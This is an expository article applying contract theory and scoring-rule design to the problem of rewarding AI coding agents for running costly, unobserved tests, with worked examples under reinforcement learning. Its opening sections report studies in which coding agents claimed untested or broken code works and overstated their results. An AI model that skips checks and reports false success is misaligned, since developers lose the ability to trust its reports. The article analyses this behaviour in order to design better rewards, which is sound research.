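# Paying for unseen checking: contract theory on costly information and the grading of AI agents

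## What is the problem of paying for information that nobody sees being gathered?

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how one party can reward another whose conduct it cannot fully observe. Much of it concerns production, as when a firm pays a salesperson whose sales depend partly on effort the firm never sees. A smaller part, called delegated expertise, concerns people who gather information for someone else, such as consultants and talent scouts. The client receives their report but sees neither how carefully they looked nor what they found. Developers who train AI agents by reward face a similar problem, because these agents now do long pieces of work and then report the results themselves.

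Suppose a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands for a developer, has just finished changing a program. Before reporting, it can run a test that takes time and computation. It then reports either "works" or "not confirmed", and it can give either report without running the test.

Contract theory calls whoever sets the reward the *principal* and, in this case, the coding agent the *agent*. The *state* is whether the program works. Running the test is a *check*, a step that takes effort and gives the agent information about the state before it reports. If the principal cannot observe whether the agent ran the test, and so cannot pay for it directly, the choice to run it is *hidden effort*, which economists also call moral hazard. The test result is a *hidden finding* if only the agent knows it and can misreport it.

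A *contract* is a rule, fixed in advance, that sets the agent's payment based on what the principal can observe. Anything the rule can depend on is *contractible*. Here, that means the report and perhaps, later on, whether the program worked. The contract is *incentive compatible* if the agent does at least as well, on average and after costs, by running the test and truthfully reporting its result as by doing anything else. *Limited liability* sets a minimum payment, usually zero, so the principal can withhold a reward but cannot impose a fine.

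Agents sometimes make claims about finished work that the record does not support. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. They also classified 339 claims that agents had conceded or corrected after a user objected, and 69.3% of these overstated what the work had achieved. In one case the agent rebuilt a plugin, ran a 19-millisecond test against a mock client instead of a more demanding check, and told the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next try.

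These figures do not measure skipped tests, since Yang and colleagues did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because no test backed it. *AgentSWE* (2026), which sets coding agents to build and improve other agents, comes closer to measuring them. Its records contradicted nine of the final reports, and in all nine the agent claimed to have completed the task. Six of the nine came from tasks that required building a new agent, and in four of those six the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The errors therefore all overstated success, as one would expect if agents are rewarded more for reporting "works" than "not confirmed", though neither study traces the pattern to a particular reward.

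### Looking and telling

The simplest contract is a flat fee, which pays the same whatever the agent reports. *Collusion and the Organization of Delegated Expertise* (Gromb and Martimort, 2007) models an expert who assesses a risky project for a client. If the expert already knew the answer and had no stake in the decision, a flat fee would be enough, because the expert would gain nothing by lying. But a flat fee gives the expert no reason to find the answer, since the expert can save the effort of looking, report anything and still collect the fee.

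Paying more for one of the reports does not help, because the agent then does best to give the better-paid report every time, whether or not it ran the test. The payment has to depend on something that bears on the state and that the agent does not control. The best contract in Gromb and Martimort's model pays a reward for a positive report if the project then succeeds, nothing if it fails, and a fixed amount for a negative report. For the coding agent, "works" would pay only if the program later worked, and "not confirmed" would pay a modest sum regardless.

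The reward therefore has to get the agent both to look and to report truthfully what it saw. Gromb and Martimort show that, in their model, any contract that makes looking worthwhile must also make honesty worthwhile, because an expert who would give a positive report whatever the evidence has no reason to gather it. But a contract can make honesty worthwhile without making looking worthwhile, as the flat fee does.

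The problem is difficult mostly because the agent's effort and its finding are both hidden. *Buying Opinions* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) notes that if the principal could observe the learning itself, it could pay just enough to cover the agent's cost when the agent did the work, and nothing otherwise. If the effort is hidden but the finding is verifiable, like a test log that nobody can forge, the principal can pay based on the finding. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (Xia, 2025) cites earlier work showing that the principal then does as well as if it paid for the investigation itself, provided both sides are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average payoffs.

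Whitmeyer and Zhang's main result is that, even when both are hidden, the principal can write a contract under which the agent acquires any information it is able to acquire and reports it honestly, as long as the true state is contractible. If the agent is risk-neutral and fines are possible, this need cost the principal no more than it would if the learning were observable. Under limited liability, it can cost more. A principal that cannot fine the agent for a careless report of "works" may have to pay more for honest checking instead, and the agent then keeps a surplus over its costs, which economists call a rent. Whitmeyer and Zhang call the situation "hopeless" if the principal has no source of information about the state except the agent.

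### Why a bonus for good output does not buy checking

In the standard model of hidden effort, the agent works but doesn't report anything. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which the agent can do nothing, work at a cost of 1, or work harder at a cost of 2. The principal sees only the outcome. Working harder raises the chance of the best outcome from 1/2 to 5/6. If the principal pays 3 for that outcome and nothing otherwise, working harder raises the agent's expected pay from 1.5 to 2.5, which just covers the extra cost. The bonus can motivate effort the principal doesn't see because effort affects the outcome.

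Testing a finished program does not change whether it works. Xia makes the general point that production changes the probabilities of outcomes, while information does not change the probabilities of the states. Suppose the developer pays the agent 10 whenever its change to the program works, and seven in ten changes do. The agent's expected pay is 7 whether or not it tests, so testing only subtracts its cost. The incentive to test comes from differences in pay between reports in the same state, so a bonus that every report earns equally does not add to it.

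Actual coding work mixes the two cases. An agent that finds a failure can repair the program, so the test can change the output, and a bonus for working code gives the agent some reason to run it. The problem is purely one of information when the agent would hand over the same program whatever the test result, because it cannot find the fault or has no budget left to fix it. The principal still wants to know whether the program works.

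In *Essays on the Principal-Expert Problem*, Zermeño Vallés (2012) finds that contracts suited to workers can do badly when used for experts. In one of his examples, an expert chooses between two decisions for a client and receives a bonus if output is high enough. The expert then takes one of the decisions too often, and gathers less information than it would under a contract that leaves the decisions undistorted. A contract that lets the expert choose how to be paid does better. For example, a gambler's adviser might choose before a basketball game between a payment if the Celtics win and a payment if the Lakers win. That choice is worth more to an adviser who has studied the teams. The coding agent's report can serve the same purpose, because an agent that reports "works" is choosing the payment that depends on the program working.

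### From accounting to AI

The field shares its name with "Delegated Expertise", a 1987 paper by Demski and Sappington in the *Journal of Accounting Research*. In their model, an expert plans before acting, and the principal cannot verify the planning. As Gromb and Martimort summarise it, the expert gathers information and then makes a production choice, which is also hidden. When production has only two possible outcomes, the hidden production choice adds nothing to the cost of motivating the planning. Whitmeyer and Zhang name Richard Lambert and Kent Osband as two other pioneers. Lambert (1986) studied an expert who assesses whether to undertake a project, and Osband (1989) studied a principal who does not know how costly information is for the expert.

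Later papers loosened the assumptions. Gromb and Martimort allowed for several experts who might collude. Whitmeyer and Zhang let the agent choose what to learn about as well as how much. Xia dropped the requirement that the principal observe the true state, and studied what the principal can achieve with a noisy signal of it. In *Brave New Data* (2026), the agent starts with private knowledge and can acquire evidence that it may withhold but cannot fabricate. *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion* (2026) lists AI auditing among its applications.

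Nobody pays a language model a wage. Developers shape its behaviour partly through reinforcement learning, which works by trial and scoring. Researchers call the model being trained a *policy*: given the text so far, including the output of any commands it has run, it assigns a probability to each possible next step. One complete attempt at a task is a *rollout*. A grader, which may be a program or another model, turns the rollout into a number, the *reward*. Training then adjusts the model's internal weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more probable. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write the goal as

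J(θ) = E[R(τ)],

where θ stands for the weights, τ for a rollout, R(τ) for its reward, and E for the average over the rollouts that the model produces.

One widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model attempts the same task several times. As *SAPO* (2026) describes it for agents, GRPO scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose the coding agent makes eight attempts, and two earn 1 while six earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the steps in the two successful attempts and lowers it for the steps in the other six.

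In this basic form, one score covers everything the agent did in a rollout. If one of the two successful attempts skipped the test and guessed "works" correctly, training reinforces the skipping too. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every score is zero and the group has no effect on training. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) illustrates this with a hard question on which all eight attempts fail. Some variants don't divide by the standard deviation. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) omits this step when rewarding models for stating their confidence accurately, because it can inflate small differences in reward.

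The reward function thus acts as a payment schedule. The designer fixes it in advance, and it can depend only on what the grader sees. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) developed this comparison at length in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts fall short because nobody can foresee every circumstance, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some relevant facts. Reward functions fall short for similar reasons, with the limits of known training techniques replacing those of courts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

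One of their illustrations, taken from the economics of incentives, resembles the problem of checking. A car repair shop that pays its mechanics for completed repairs gives them a reason to mislead customers about which repairs they need. The shop can count repairs but cannot easily measure how reliable a diagnosis is. A coding agent rewarded for completed tasks is in much the same position as the mechanics.

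Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also raise an obvious objection to their own comparison. A human agent arrives with its own interests, whereas the designer gives an AI system its goal. They reply that a conflict still appears when the stated reward differs from the designer's real aim, because the system then does well on the reward at the expense of the aim. This reply is plausible but general. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes their work as mostly a conceptual framework, and the framework does not specify how large a reward must be before an agent runs a test.

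The theory of delegated expertise gives such conditions, but it derives them for an expert who weighs expected payments against costs before acting. GRPO only makes responses that scored above their group's average more probable. Does the comparison between rewards and contracts hold for checking, so that a reward that would lead a hired expert to run the test also trains a model to run it?

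## When does a reward make a check worth its cost?

Suppose first that the coding agent behaves like a hired expert and cannot repair anything. It has finished its change, and the program works with probability q. The agent can run a test that always gives the right answer and costs c, measured in the same units as the reward. For reporting "works", it receives 1 if the program works and −L if it doesn't, so L is the penalty for a false claim of success. For the safe report, "not confirmed", it receives a fixed payment s between 0 and 1 in either case.

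These payoffs and all the numbers for the coding agent below are illustrative, but the structure is standard. When L = 0, it is Gromb and Martimort's model in the special case where the expert's signal is perfectly accurate.

### Two ways to skip the test

An agent that claims "works" without testing earns 1 with probability q and loses L otherwise. An agent that plays safe without testing earns s. An agent that tests and reports the result earns 1 when the program works and s when it doesn't, less the cost of the test. On average:

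| What the agent does | Average reward, after costs |
|---|---|
| Claims "works" without testing | q − (1 − q)L |
| Reports "not confirmed" without testing | s |
| Tests and reports the result | q + (1 − q)s − c |

Subtracting one row from another gives the two conditions. Testing does at least as well as an unchecked claim if

c ≤ (1 − q)(s + L),

and at least as well as an unchecked safe report if

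c ≤ q(1 − s).

A test has value only when it changes the agent's report. An agent that would otherwise claim "works" benefits only if the program is broken, which has probability 1 − q. It then receives s instead of losing L. An agent that would otherwise give the safe report benefits only if the program works, when it receives 1 instead of s.

The reward has to satisfy both conditions, since an agent that skips the test will give whichever unchecked report earns the larger reward. Liu and Saona (2026) generalize this in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, where the agent looks only if the cost is below what it gains over the best it could do uninformed. Keppo and Li (2025), in *Three Tiers and Thresholds*, find the same two temptations in venture capital, where an analyst paid only for successful investments is tempted to exaggerate their promise, and one paid only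 for caution is tempted to understate it.

If the test's cost c is positive, the two conditions also rule out running the test and then lying about the result. Checking then beats an unchecked claim only if s is greater than −L, so an agent that has seen the test fail prefers the safe report to a false claim. Checking beats an unchecked safe report only if s is less than 1, so an agent that has seen the test pass prefers to say so. This is the algebra behind Gromb and Martimort's finding that a contract that makes checking worthwhile also makes honesty worthwhile.

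Suppose an agent's work is right nine times in ten (q = 0.9), and the reward is 1 for a true claim of success and 0 otherwise. Then s = L = 0, and the test beats an unchecked claim only if c ≤ 0, so no test with a positive cost is worth running. The agent would report "works" without the test, so a pass changes nothing, and after a fail it earns zero whichever report it gives.

Suppose instead that the test costs 0.05 and there is still no penalty. The condition against unchecked claims requires 0.1 × s to be at least 0.05, so s must be at least 0.5. The condition against unchecked safe reports requires 0.9 × (1 − s) to be at least 0.05, so s can be at most about 0.94. At s = 0.7, testing earns 0.92 on average, an unchecked claim 0.90 and an unchecked safe report 0.70. At s = 0.3, testing earns 0.88, less than the 0.90 from claiming "works" untested. At s = 0.96, testing earns about 0.95,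 less than the 0.96 from reporting "not confirmed" every time.

Without a penalty, setting s = q supports the most expensive test. Both conditions then allow a cost of up to q(1 − q), which is 0.09 for this agent. At s = q, an agent that skips the test is indifferent between the two reports. Gromb and Martimort find the same indifference in the cheapest contract that gets their expert to look.

Raising the safe payment s or the penalty L discourages unchecked claims equally, because the condition for deterring them depends only on the sum s + L. But raising s also makes it more attractive to play safe without looking, while raising L does not. With s = 0 and L = 0.5, the agent will still pay 0.05 for the test and has almost no temptation to answer "not confirmed" without running it. The principal also pays less on average. Limited liability rules out such a penalty for many human experts.

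### Rare failures

The condition against unchecked claims contains the factor 1 − q, the chance that the work is wrong. As the agent becomes more reliable, that factor shrinks, and the test has to be cheaper or the stakes higher for the agent to run it. For a test that costs 0.05:

| Chance the work is right (q) | Smallest s + L | Largest s | Smallest penalty that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 | none |
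| 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.94 | none |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.94 | none |
| 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.95 | none |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 5.00 | 0.95 | 4.05 |

Without a penalty, the range of workable safe payments narrows as q rises and disappears at q ≈ 0.947. Above that, any s large enough to deter unchecked claims also makes the agent prefer to take the safe payment without checking. At q = 0.99, the agent must stand to lose about four times what it can earn from a true claim.

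A reward that works for one agent can therefore fail for a better one. With s at 0.9 and no penalty, an agent whose programs are right 94% of the time tests everything and never makes a false claim. If it improves to 95%, the test is worth only 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 to it, which is less than the cost. It stops testing, and 5 in every 100 of its reports are false.

The same reward also fails on hard tasks. With s = 0.9, an agent whose chance of success is below one half does better to report "not confirmed" without running the test. So this reward buys tests only when q lies between 0.5 and about 0.944. Lowering s to 0.5 moves the range to between 0.1 and 0.9, which covers more of the hard tasks and fewer of the easy ones. (What a designer should actually pay for a safe report depends on more than this.)

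Some of the decline in testing is justified, because a test is worth less to the developer too as failures become rare. Suppose a false "works" leaves the developer worse off by H than a safe report would. Compared with an unchecked claim, a test is then worth at most (1 − q)H to the developer. The agent's condition has s + L in place of H, so the two agree on when to test if s + L = H. If a false claim does far more damage than the reward reflects, the agent may skip tests the developer would want. With q = 0.99 and H = 100, the developer would spend up to 1 on the test, but an agent facing s = 0.9 and no penalty would spend at most 0.009.

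If the principal can raise the payments without limit, it can get the expert to run the test at any q below 1, but the payments needed rise quickly as q approaches 1. With a perfectly accurate signal, Gromb and Martimort's cheapest contract pays c/(1 − q) for a negative report and c/(q(1 − q)) for a positive report that proves right. The expert's surplus over its costs is also c/(1 − q). For a check costing 0.05, that surplus is 0.5 at q = 0.9 and 5 at q = 0.99, a hundred times the cost of the check. Gromb and Martimort explain that incentives are weaker when the expert can easily guess the signal without observing it.

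If the reward is capped, a more complex payment rule does not help much either. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) calculates the most that looking can add to a forecaster's expected reward when every payment lies between 0 and 1. This maximum gain is proportional to the chance of the less likely outcome, so effort is easiest to motivate when the two outcomes are about equally likely. For a nearly perfect check on the coding agent's work, the formula gives a gain of about 1 − q. At q = 0.99, no reward between 0 and 1 can motivate a test that costs more than about 0.01. The simple contract with a fixed safe payment already reaches q(1 − q), or 0.0099.

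Li and Libgober also work out a case that resembles hunting for a bug. Searching costs c per unit of time and, if the bug exists, finds conclusive evidence of it at rate λ. If the chance that the bug exists starts below c/λ, no capped reward can get the expert to start searching. With c = 0.2 and λ = 1, that chance must be at least one in five.

People seem to respond to reliability in a similar way. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had recruiters assess job applications with help from an AI. Recruiters with the higher-quality AI made less accurate assessments than those with the lower-quality AI, who spent more time on the résumés and were less likely to accept the AI's recommended candidate automatically. Effort may not fully explain this, because the recruiters with the weaker AI also learned to work with it better. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial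 Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans show theoretically that a principal who wants a human to put in effort may choose to invest less in making the AI reliable.

### When the agent can repair what it finds

So far a failed test has changed only the report. Suppose now that after a failed test the agent can repair the program with probability f, at no extra cost, and knows whether the repair succeeded. A failure then leads to a reward of 1 with probability f and to s otherwise. Testing beats an unchecked claim if

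c ≤ (1 − q)(s + L + f(1 − s)),

and beats an unchecked safe report if c ≤ (1 − s)(q + (1 − q)f). Both limits are higher than before, because the test now leads to more programs that work.

This means a plain pass/fail reward can motivate a check. With s = L = 0, the limit set by unchecked claims rises from zero to (1 − q)f. If q = 0.9 and the agent can fix half the faults it finds, the limit is 0.05, just enough to cover the test in the earlier example. The limit still shrinks as failures become rarer, and at q = 0.99 it is 0.005 for the same agent.

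However, the pass/fail reward does not ensure honest reports. Consider an agent that ran the test, saw it fail, tried a repair and saw that fail too. It knows the program is broken, but "works" and "not confirmed" both earn it zero, so it has no reason to prefer the truth. If the grader sometimes misses broken programs, the agent has a reason to lie. Gromb and Martimort's link between looking and honesty depends on the information being useful only for the report. Once the agent can also use it to earn more by improving the program, a reward can lead the agent to run the test and still leave the report worthless. If the grader always catches broken programs, any positive s or L restores the agent's preference for a true report.

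A high safe payment also discourages repair, because a successful repair raises the agent's reward only from s to 1. If an attempt costs 0.1 and succeeds half the time, the agent will try only if 0.5 × (1 − s) is at least 0.1, so s can be at most 0.8. At s = 0.9, it would find the fault, report "not confirmed" and stop. A penalty for false claims does not have this effect, since an agent that reports honestly never incurs it.

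### When looking may turn up nothing

Many checks sometimes give no answer. An agent may search a long log for the cause of an error and find nothing either way. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard result for this case, and *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) states it in terms of a student and an instructor.

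The student faces a question with two possible answers, each equally likely to be right. Studying costs c and reveals the right answer with probability p. Otherwise the student learns nothing. The student then gives one of the two answers or reports "no finding", and the instructor, who knows the right answer but not whether the student studied, awards a score between zero and some maximum B. The smallest maximum that gets the student to study and report truthfully is

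B = 2c/p.

The rule awards all of B for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one, and half of B, or c/p, for "no finding".

"No finding" pays B/2 because a student who has learned nothing can guess and be right half the time. If it paid less, the student might still study, but would guess whenever studying turned up nothing. If it paid more, a student could collect the larger sum without studying, and the instructor would have to raise B to keep studying worthwhile. When it pays B/2, a student who doesn't study expects B/2, while a student who does gets B with probability p and B/2 otherwise, before costs. Studying therefore adds pB/2 to the expected reward, which covers the cost c when B is at least 2c/p. No other truthful scoring rule with the same maximum can add more, according to Li and colleagues' general theorem.

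Suppose studying costs 0.1 and succeeds half the time. The formula gives a maximum score of 2 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.4, with 0.2 for "no finding". A student who studies earns 0.4 half the time and 0.2 the other half, an average of 0.3, or 0.2 after the cost of studying. Guessing without studying earns 0.4 half the time, an average of 0.2, and reporting "no finding" without studying also earns 0.2. The student is therefore indifferent between the three options, and a slightly larger maximum would make studying the best one. The instructor awards 0.3 on average for work that cost the student 0.1.

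The maximum reward must be larger when success is less likely. If studying reveals the answer one time in ten, the same cost of 0.1 requires a maximum of 2. An instructor who cannot award more than 1 can motivate this student only if studying reveals the answer at least one time in five.

If studying always reveals the answer, so that p = 1, a maximum score of 1 makes studying worthwhile at a cost of up to 0.5. The coding agent also has a perfect test, but at q = 0.5 its reward, with no penalty, makes testing worthwhile only up to a cost of 0.25. This is because the student gets full marks for a correct "no", whereas the coding agent gets the same fixed payment for "not confirmed" whether or not the program is broken. To pay more for a correct warning, the grader must find out what would have happened without it. Gromb and Martimort's client doesn't learn whether a rejected project would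 have failed, because the client never undertakes a project the expert has rejected.

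## Which scoring rule gives the strongest reason to check when the reward is capped?

Now suppose the grader learns whether the program works, whatever the agent reports. A hidden test suite could reveal this during training. The grader can then reward a correct report of "broken" as well as one of "works", and it can ask the agent for a probability instead of a verdict.

A *scoring rule* turns the agent's stated probability and the eventual truth into a payment. It is *proper* if an agent that wants the highest average payment does best by stating what it believes. The best-known proper rule is the quadratic rule, or Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Let r be the stated probability that the program works. In the version that stays between 0 and 1, the rule pays

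1 − (1 − r)² if the program works, and 1 − r² if it is broken.

An agent that believes the chance is p and reports r expects a reward of 1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r². The slope of this expression in r is 2(p − r), so the agent does best by reporting r = p, which gives it an expected reward of 1 − p(1 − p).

Properness does not depend on how the agent arrived at p. If nine in ten of its programs work, an agent that has never run a test can truthfully report 0.9 every time. A flat payment of 1 is weakly proper, because no report earns more than the truthful one, but it gives the agent no reason to check. Dividing every payment in a strictly proper rule by 100 and then adding 0.99 keeps the truth strictly the best report and the payments between 0 and 1, but makes the incentive to check a hundred times weaker.

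Li and colleagues therefore look for the rule that maximises the expected gain from looking. This gain is the average score of an agent that looks and reports its new belief, minus the average score of one that reports its original belief. They limit every payment to between 0 and 1, because otherwise the principal could increase the gain indefinitely by scaling up the payments. The rule with the largest gain can motivate the agent to do the check that takes the most effort.

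### One noisy check under three rules

Suppose an agent's program works with probability q = 0.9, and the agent has an imperfect test. The test passes 19 of every 21 working programs and fails 4 of every 7 broken ones. A pass, which has probability 6/7, raises the agent's belief that the program works from 0.9 to 0.95. A fail, which has probability 1/7, lowers it to 0.6.

Plain accuracy grading gives 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Even after a failed test, "works" has a 0.6 chance of being correct, so the agent says "works" whatever the test shows. It is right 90% of the time with or without the test, so the gain from checking is 0.

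Under the Brier score, the agent expects a score of 0.91 without the test. With the test, it expects 0.9525 after a pass and 0.76 after a fail, which average 0.925 when weighted by the probability of each result. The gain of 0.015 equals the variance of the agent's belief after the test, as it always does under the Brier score.

A third rule pays 1 for a correct "broken", 1/9 for a correct "works" and nothing for a wrong verdict. Without the test, either verdict earns 0.1 on average. After a pass, "works" earns an average of 0.95/9, or about 0.106. After a fail, "broken" earns an average of 0.4. Running the test raises the overall average to about 0.148, a gain of about 0.048, which is three times the gain from the Brier score. No other proper rule with the same cap gives this agent a larger gain.

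| Rule | Gain from the noisy test | Gain from a perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.015 | 0.09 |
| 1/9 for a correct "works", 1 for a correct "broken" | 0.048 | 0.10 |

With a perfect test, accuracy grading gives as strong a reason to check as the third rule. Its average reward is much higher, 1 instead of 0.2, which would matter to an employer but not to a developer whose rewards are only numbers. Accuracy grading fails with the noisy test because a fail isn't strong enough evidence to change the verdict. Many real checks give similarly weak evidence. A test may fail because it was badly written, and a quick read of the code rarely proves that the code is broken.

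The third rule pays nine times as much for a correct "broken" because that verdict is the more surprising one. Li and colleagues make a similar point about classrooms where students mark each other's work, where a good rule rewards a marker for spotting the rarer mistakes. The third rule assumes that the agent cannot affect whether the program works. An agent that could break its own program could then report it as broken and collect the larger payment.

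### Why the best rule has a corner

An agent with belief p expects a payment of u(p) when it reports truthfully. For the Brier score, u(p) = 1 − p + p², which is a shallow curve. John McCarthy showed in 1956 that proper rules are those for which u is convex, meaning it never bends downward.

Each report then corresponds to a straight line that touches the curve at the reported probability. The agent receives the line's height at p = 1 if the program works and its height at p = 0 if the program is broken. An agent that believes p but reports r expects a payment equal to the height of r's line at p. A convex curve lies on or above all of these lines, so no false report has a higher expected payment than the truthful one.

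The gain from looking is the average height of the curve at the beliefs the test can produce, minus its height at q. This gain is zero if the curve is straight between those beliefs, and it grows the more the curve bends there.

The cap limits how much the curve can bend. When the program works, the payment for reporting certainty that it works can be at most 1 more than the payment for reporting certainty that it's broken. When the program is broken, the reverse holds. Only these gaps matter, because adding the same amount to every report's payment in a given state doesn't change incentives.

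Li and colleagues prove that the best curve is V-shaped with its tip at the prior, which here is q. To see why, take any curve that respects the cap, mark its points at 0, q and 1, and join them with two straight lines:

- The original curve is convex, so it lies on or below these lines. The new shape is therefore at least as high at every belief the test can produce. It has the same height at q, so the gain cannot fall.
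- The new shape is no steeper than the old curve at either end. The gaps between the payments are therefore no larger, and the cap still holds.

It remains to make the corner as sharp as the cap allows. The slope can change by at most 1/max(q, 1 − q) at the tip, which gives

largest gain = A / max(q, 1 − q),

where A is the average rise in belief, counting only the results that raise it. For the noisy test, A is 6/7 × 0.05, or about 0.043, and dividing by 0.9 gives 0.048. A perfect test raises the belief from q to 1 with probability q, so A = q(1 − q) and the largest gain is min(q, 1 − q), which matches the limit that Li and Libgober calculated for capped payments.

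Accuracy grading is also V-shaped, with its tip at one half, because an agent with belief p expects a score equal to the larger of p and 1 − p. It is the best possible rule for an agent whose work is right half the time, but it gives no reason to run any check that leaves the agent's belief on the same side of one half.

### When the designer does not know the prior

The designer needs to know q to set the V-shaped payments, but doesn't need to know how good the test is. Li and colleagues show that an error in q lowers the gain by at most three times the error. This guarantee is weak when the gain is small. In the noisy example, an error of 0.02 could in principle lower the gain by 0.06, which is more than the whole gain of 0.048.

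The actual loss depends on the direction of the mistake:

| Where the designer puts the tip (true q = 0.9) | Gain from the noisy test |
|---|---|
| 0.60 or lower | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.036 |
| 0.88 | 0.045 |
| 0.90 | 0.048 |
| 0.92 | 0.028 |
| 0.95 or higher | 0 |

A designer can estimate the average success rate from past attempts, but one reward usually covers many tasks, and the agent often has some idea which are hard. If it succeeds on 99% of the easy tasks and 60% of the hard ones, a scoring rule with its tip at the overall average may suit neither group.

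The Brier score rewards any change in belief, so it always gives the agent some reason to check, but the reward for a weak check is very small. Suppose a check is equally likely to move the belief up or down by 0.05. Under the Brier score, the agent's expected gain from this check is 0.0025 at every prior. A V-shaped rule gives more when its tip is at the prior, about 0.028 if both are at 0.9 and 0.05 if both are at 0.5. It gives nothing if the tip is at one of these values and the prior is at the other.

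Li and colleagues show that if the best rule for a given prior and check would gain G, the Brier score gains at least G². The weak check at a prior of 0.5 gains exactly this minimum, since 0.05² = 0.0025. They also show that no single rule chosen without knowing the prior can guarantee more than 32G². The Brier guarantee is therefore within a factor of 32 of the best available, although that is a large factor.

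Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, make a stronger case for the quadratic rule. Their principal knows only a set of checks that the agent might have, and wants to maximize the agent's gain from checking in the worst case. When the set contains a single known check, the best rule again has a V-shaped curve. When it contains weak checks of every kind, starting from any prior, the quadratic rule is the only optimal smooth rule. The gain from a weak check depends on how sharply the curve bends at the prior, and the quadratic rule spreads its limited bend evenly, so the curve is not especially flat at any prior.

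The best rule changes again if the designer knows something about how the agent learns. Chen and Yu find that the logarithmic rule, which pays according to the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the true outcome, is best when the agent learns from repeated trials, such as flipping a coin to estimate its bias. Another flip changes the agent's belief less when the coin is nearly certain to land one way, and the logarithmic rule compensates because its expected payment curves more sharply there. However, Chen and Yu cap only the average payment to a truthful agent, not each payment. The logarithmic rule has no lower limit on its payments, so it would break a cap like the one used here.

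How much does the choice of rule matter when an agent can buy information a little at a time? Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, study an expert who must predict a coin flip and can first flip the coin any number of times, at a cost of c per flip. After n flips, one more raises the expected score by about

p(1 − p)u″(p) / (2n²),

where u″ measures how sharply the curve bends at the expert's belief p. The expert stops when this falls below c. When flips are cheap, the expert's average error is then about 0.95 × c^(1/4) times an index that depends only on the rule. A lower index is better. Neyman and colleagues compare rules under which a perfectly informed expert would earn 1 on average and an expert who always says one half would earn 0:

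| Rule | Index | Average error when a flip costs 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.253 | 0.0240 |
| Logarithmic | 0.260 | 0.0247 |
| Quadratic | 0.279 | 0.0265 |
| Spherical | 0.296 | 0.0281 |

In the coin model, the quadratic rule leaves the expert with an error only about 10% larger than the best rule does. Li and colleagues explain that this differs from their own model because, when flips take little effort, all these rules lead the expert to learn the answer almost perfectly, whereas the single check in their model either happens or doesn't. A V-shaped rule would do badly in the coin model. It is straight on either side of its tip, so the expert would stop flipping once the belief was clearly on one side.

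Two earlier papers fit this pattern less well, because their principals care about how much they pay. In Osband's 1989 model, the principal minimises the forecast's squared error plus the payments, and the best contract is quadratic. Li and colleagues point out that this result follows from Osband's restrictions on the permitted contracts. Zermeño found in 2011 that a V-shaped rule secures a given level of effort at the lowest average payment when there are two possible states.

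### Answers that are numbers

Some questions have numerical answers, such as how many seconds a program will take to run. *Incentivizing Information Acquisition* (Wu, 2026) studies an agent who estimates a number and can make the estimate more precise at a cost. The principal later compares the estimate with the truth. The principal has a fixed budget and gains nothing by leaving any of it unspent. A bounded training reward is similar, since the designer cannot exceed the maximum score and saves nothing by awarding less.

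Wu finds that for most common error distributions, the best rule is a cutoff that gives the agent the whole prize if the estimate is close enough to the truth and nothing otherwise. This holds for every cost function and any attitude to risk.

The exact condition concerns how quickly large errors become rare. Let φ(x) be the density of errors of size x, measured in units of the error's typical size. Wu defines its elasticity as

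η(x) = −xφ′(x)/φ(x),

which is the percentage by which the density falls when x rises by 1%. A cutoff is best for every cost function if and only if max{η(x), 1} never decreases as x grows. In other words, once the elasticity has passed 1, it must not fall again. For normally distributed errors η(x) = x², which satisfies the condition, as do the uniform, Laplace and logistic distributions.

The number 1 matters because when harder work raises the agent's precision by 1%, the density at a given error changes by about 1 − η percent. Errors with η below 1 become more common and those with η above 1 become rarer, so paying the full prize for errors with η below 1 rewards effort. Beyond that point, the condition ensures that smaller errors are better evidence of effort than larger ones, so the prize should cover an unbroken range around the truth. Wu shows that when the condition fails, moving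 part of the prize from a smaller error to a larger one can make the agent work harder.

For normal errors, η reaches 1 at one standard deviation. The best cutoff therefore equals the standard deviation of the agent's final error, or is wider if the agent would otherwise refuse the task. Suppose the prize is 1, and estimating a running time with a standard deviation of σ seconds costs the agent 0.1/σ. The best cutoff is then about 0.21 seconds, and the agent reduces its standard deviation to the same value and wins the prize 68% of the time. With a looser cutoff of 0.4 seconds, it reduces its standard deviation only to 0.26 seconds. With a cutoff of 0.1 seconds, the agent makes no effort because the prize is too hard to win.

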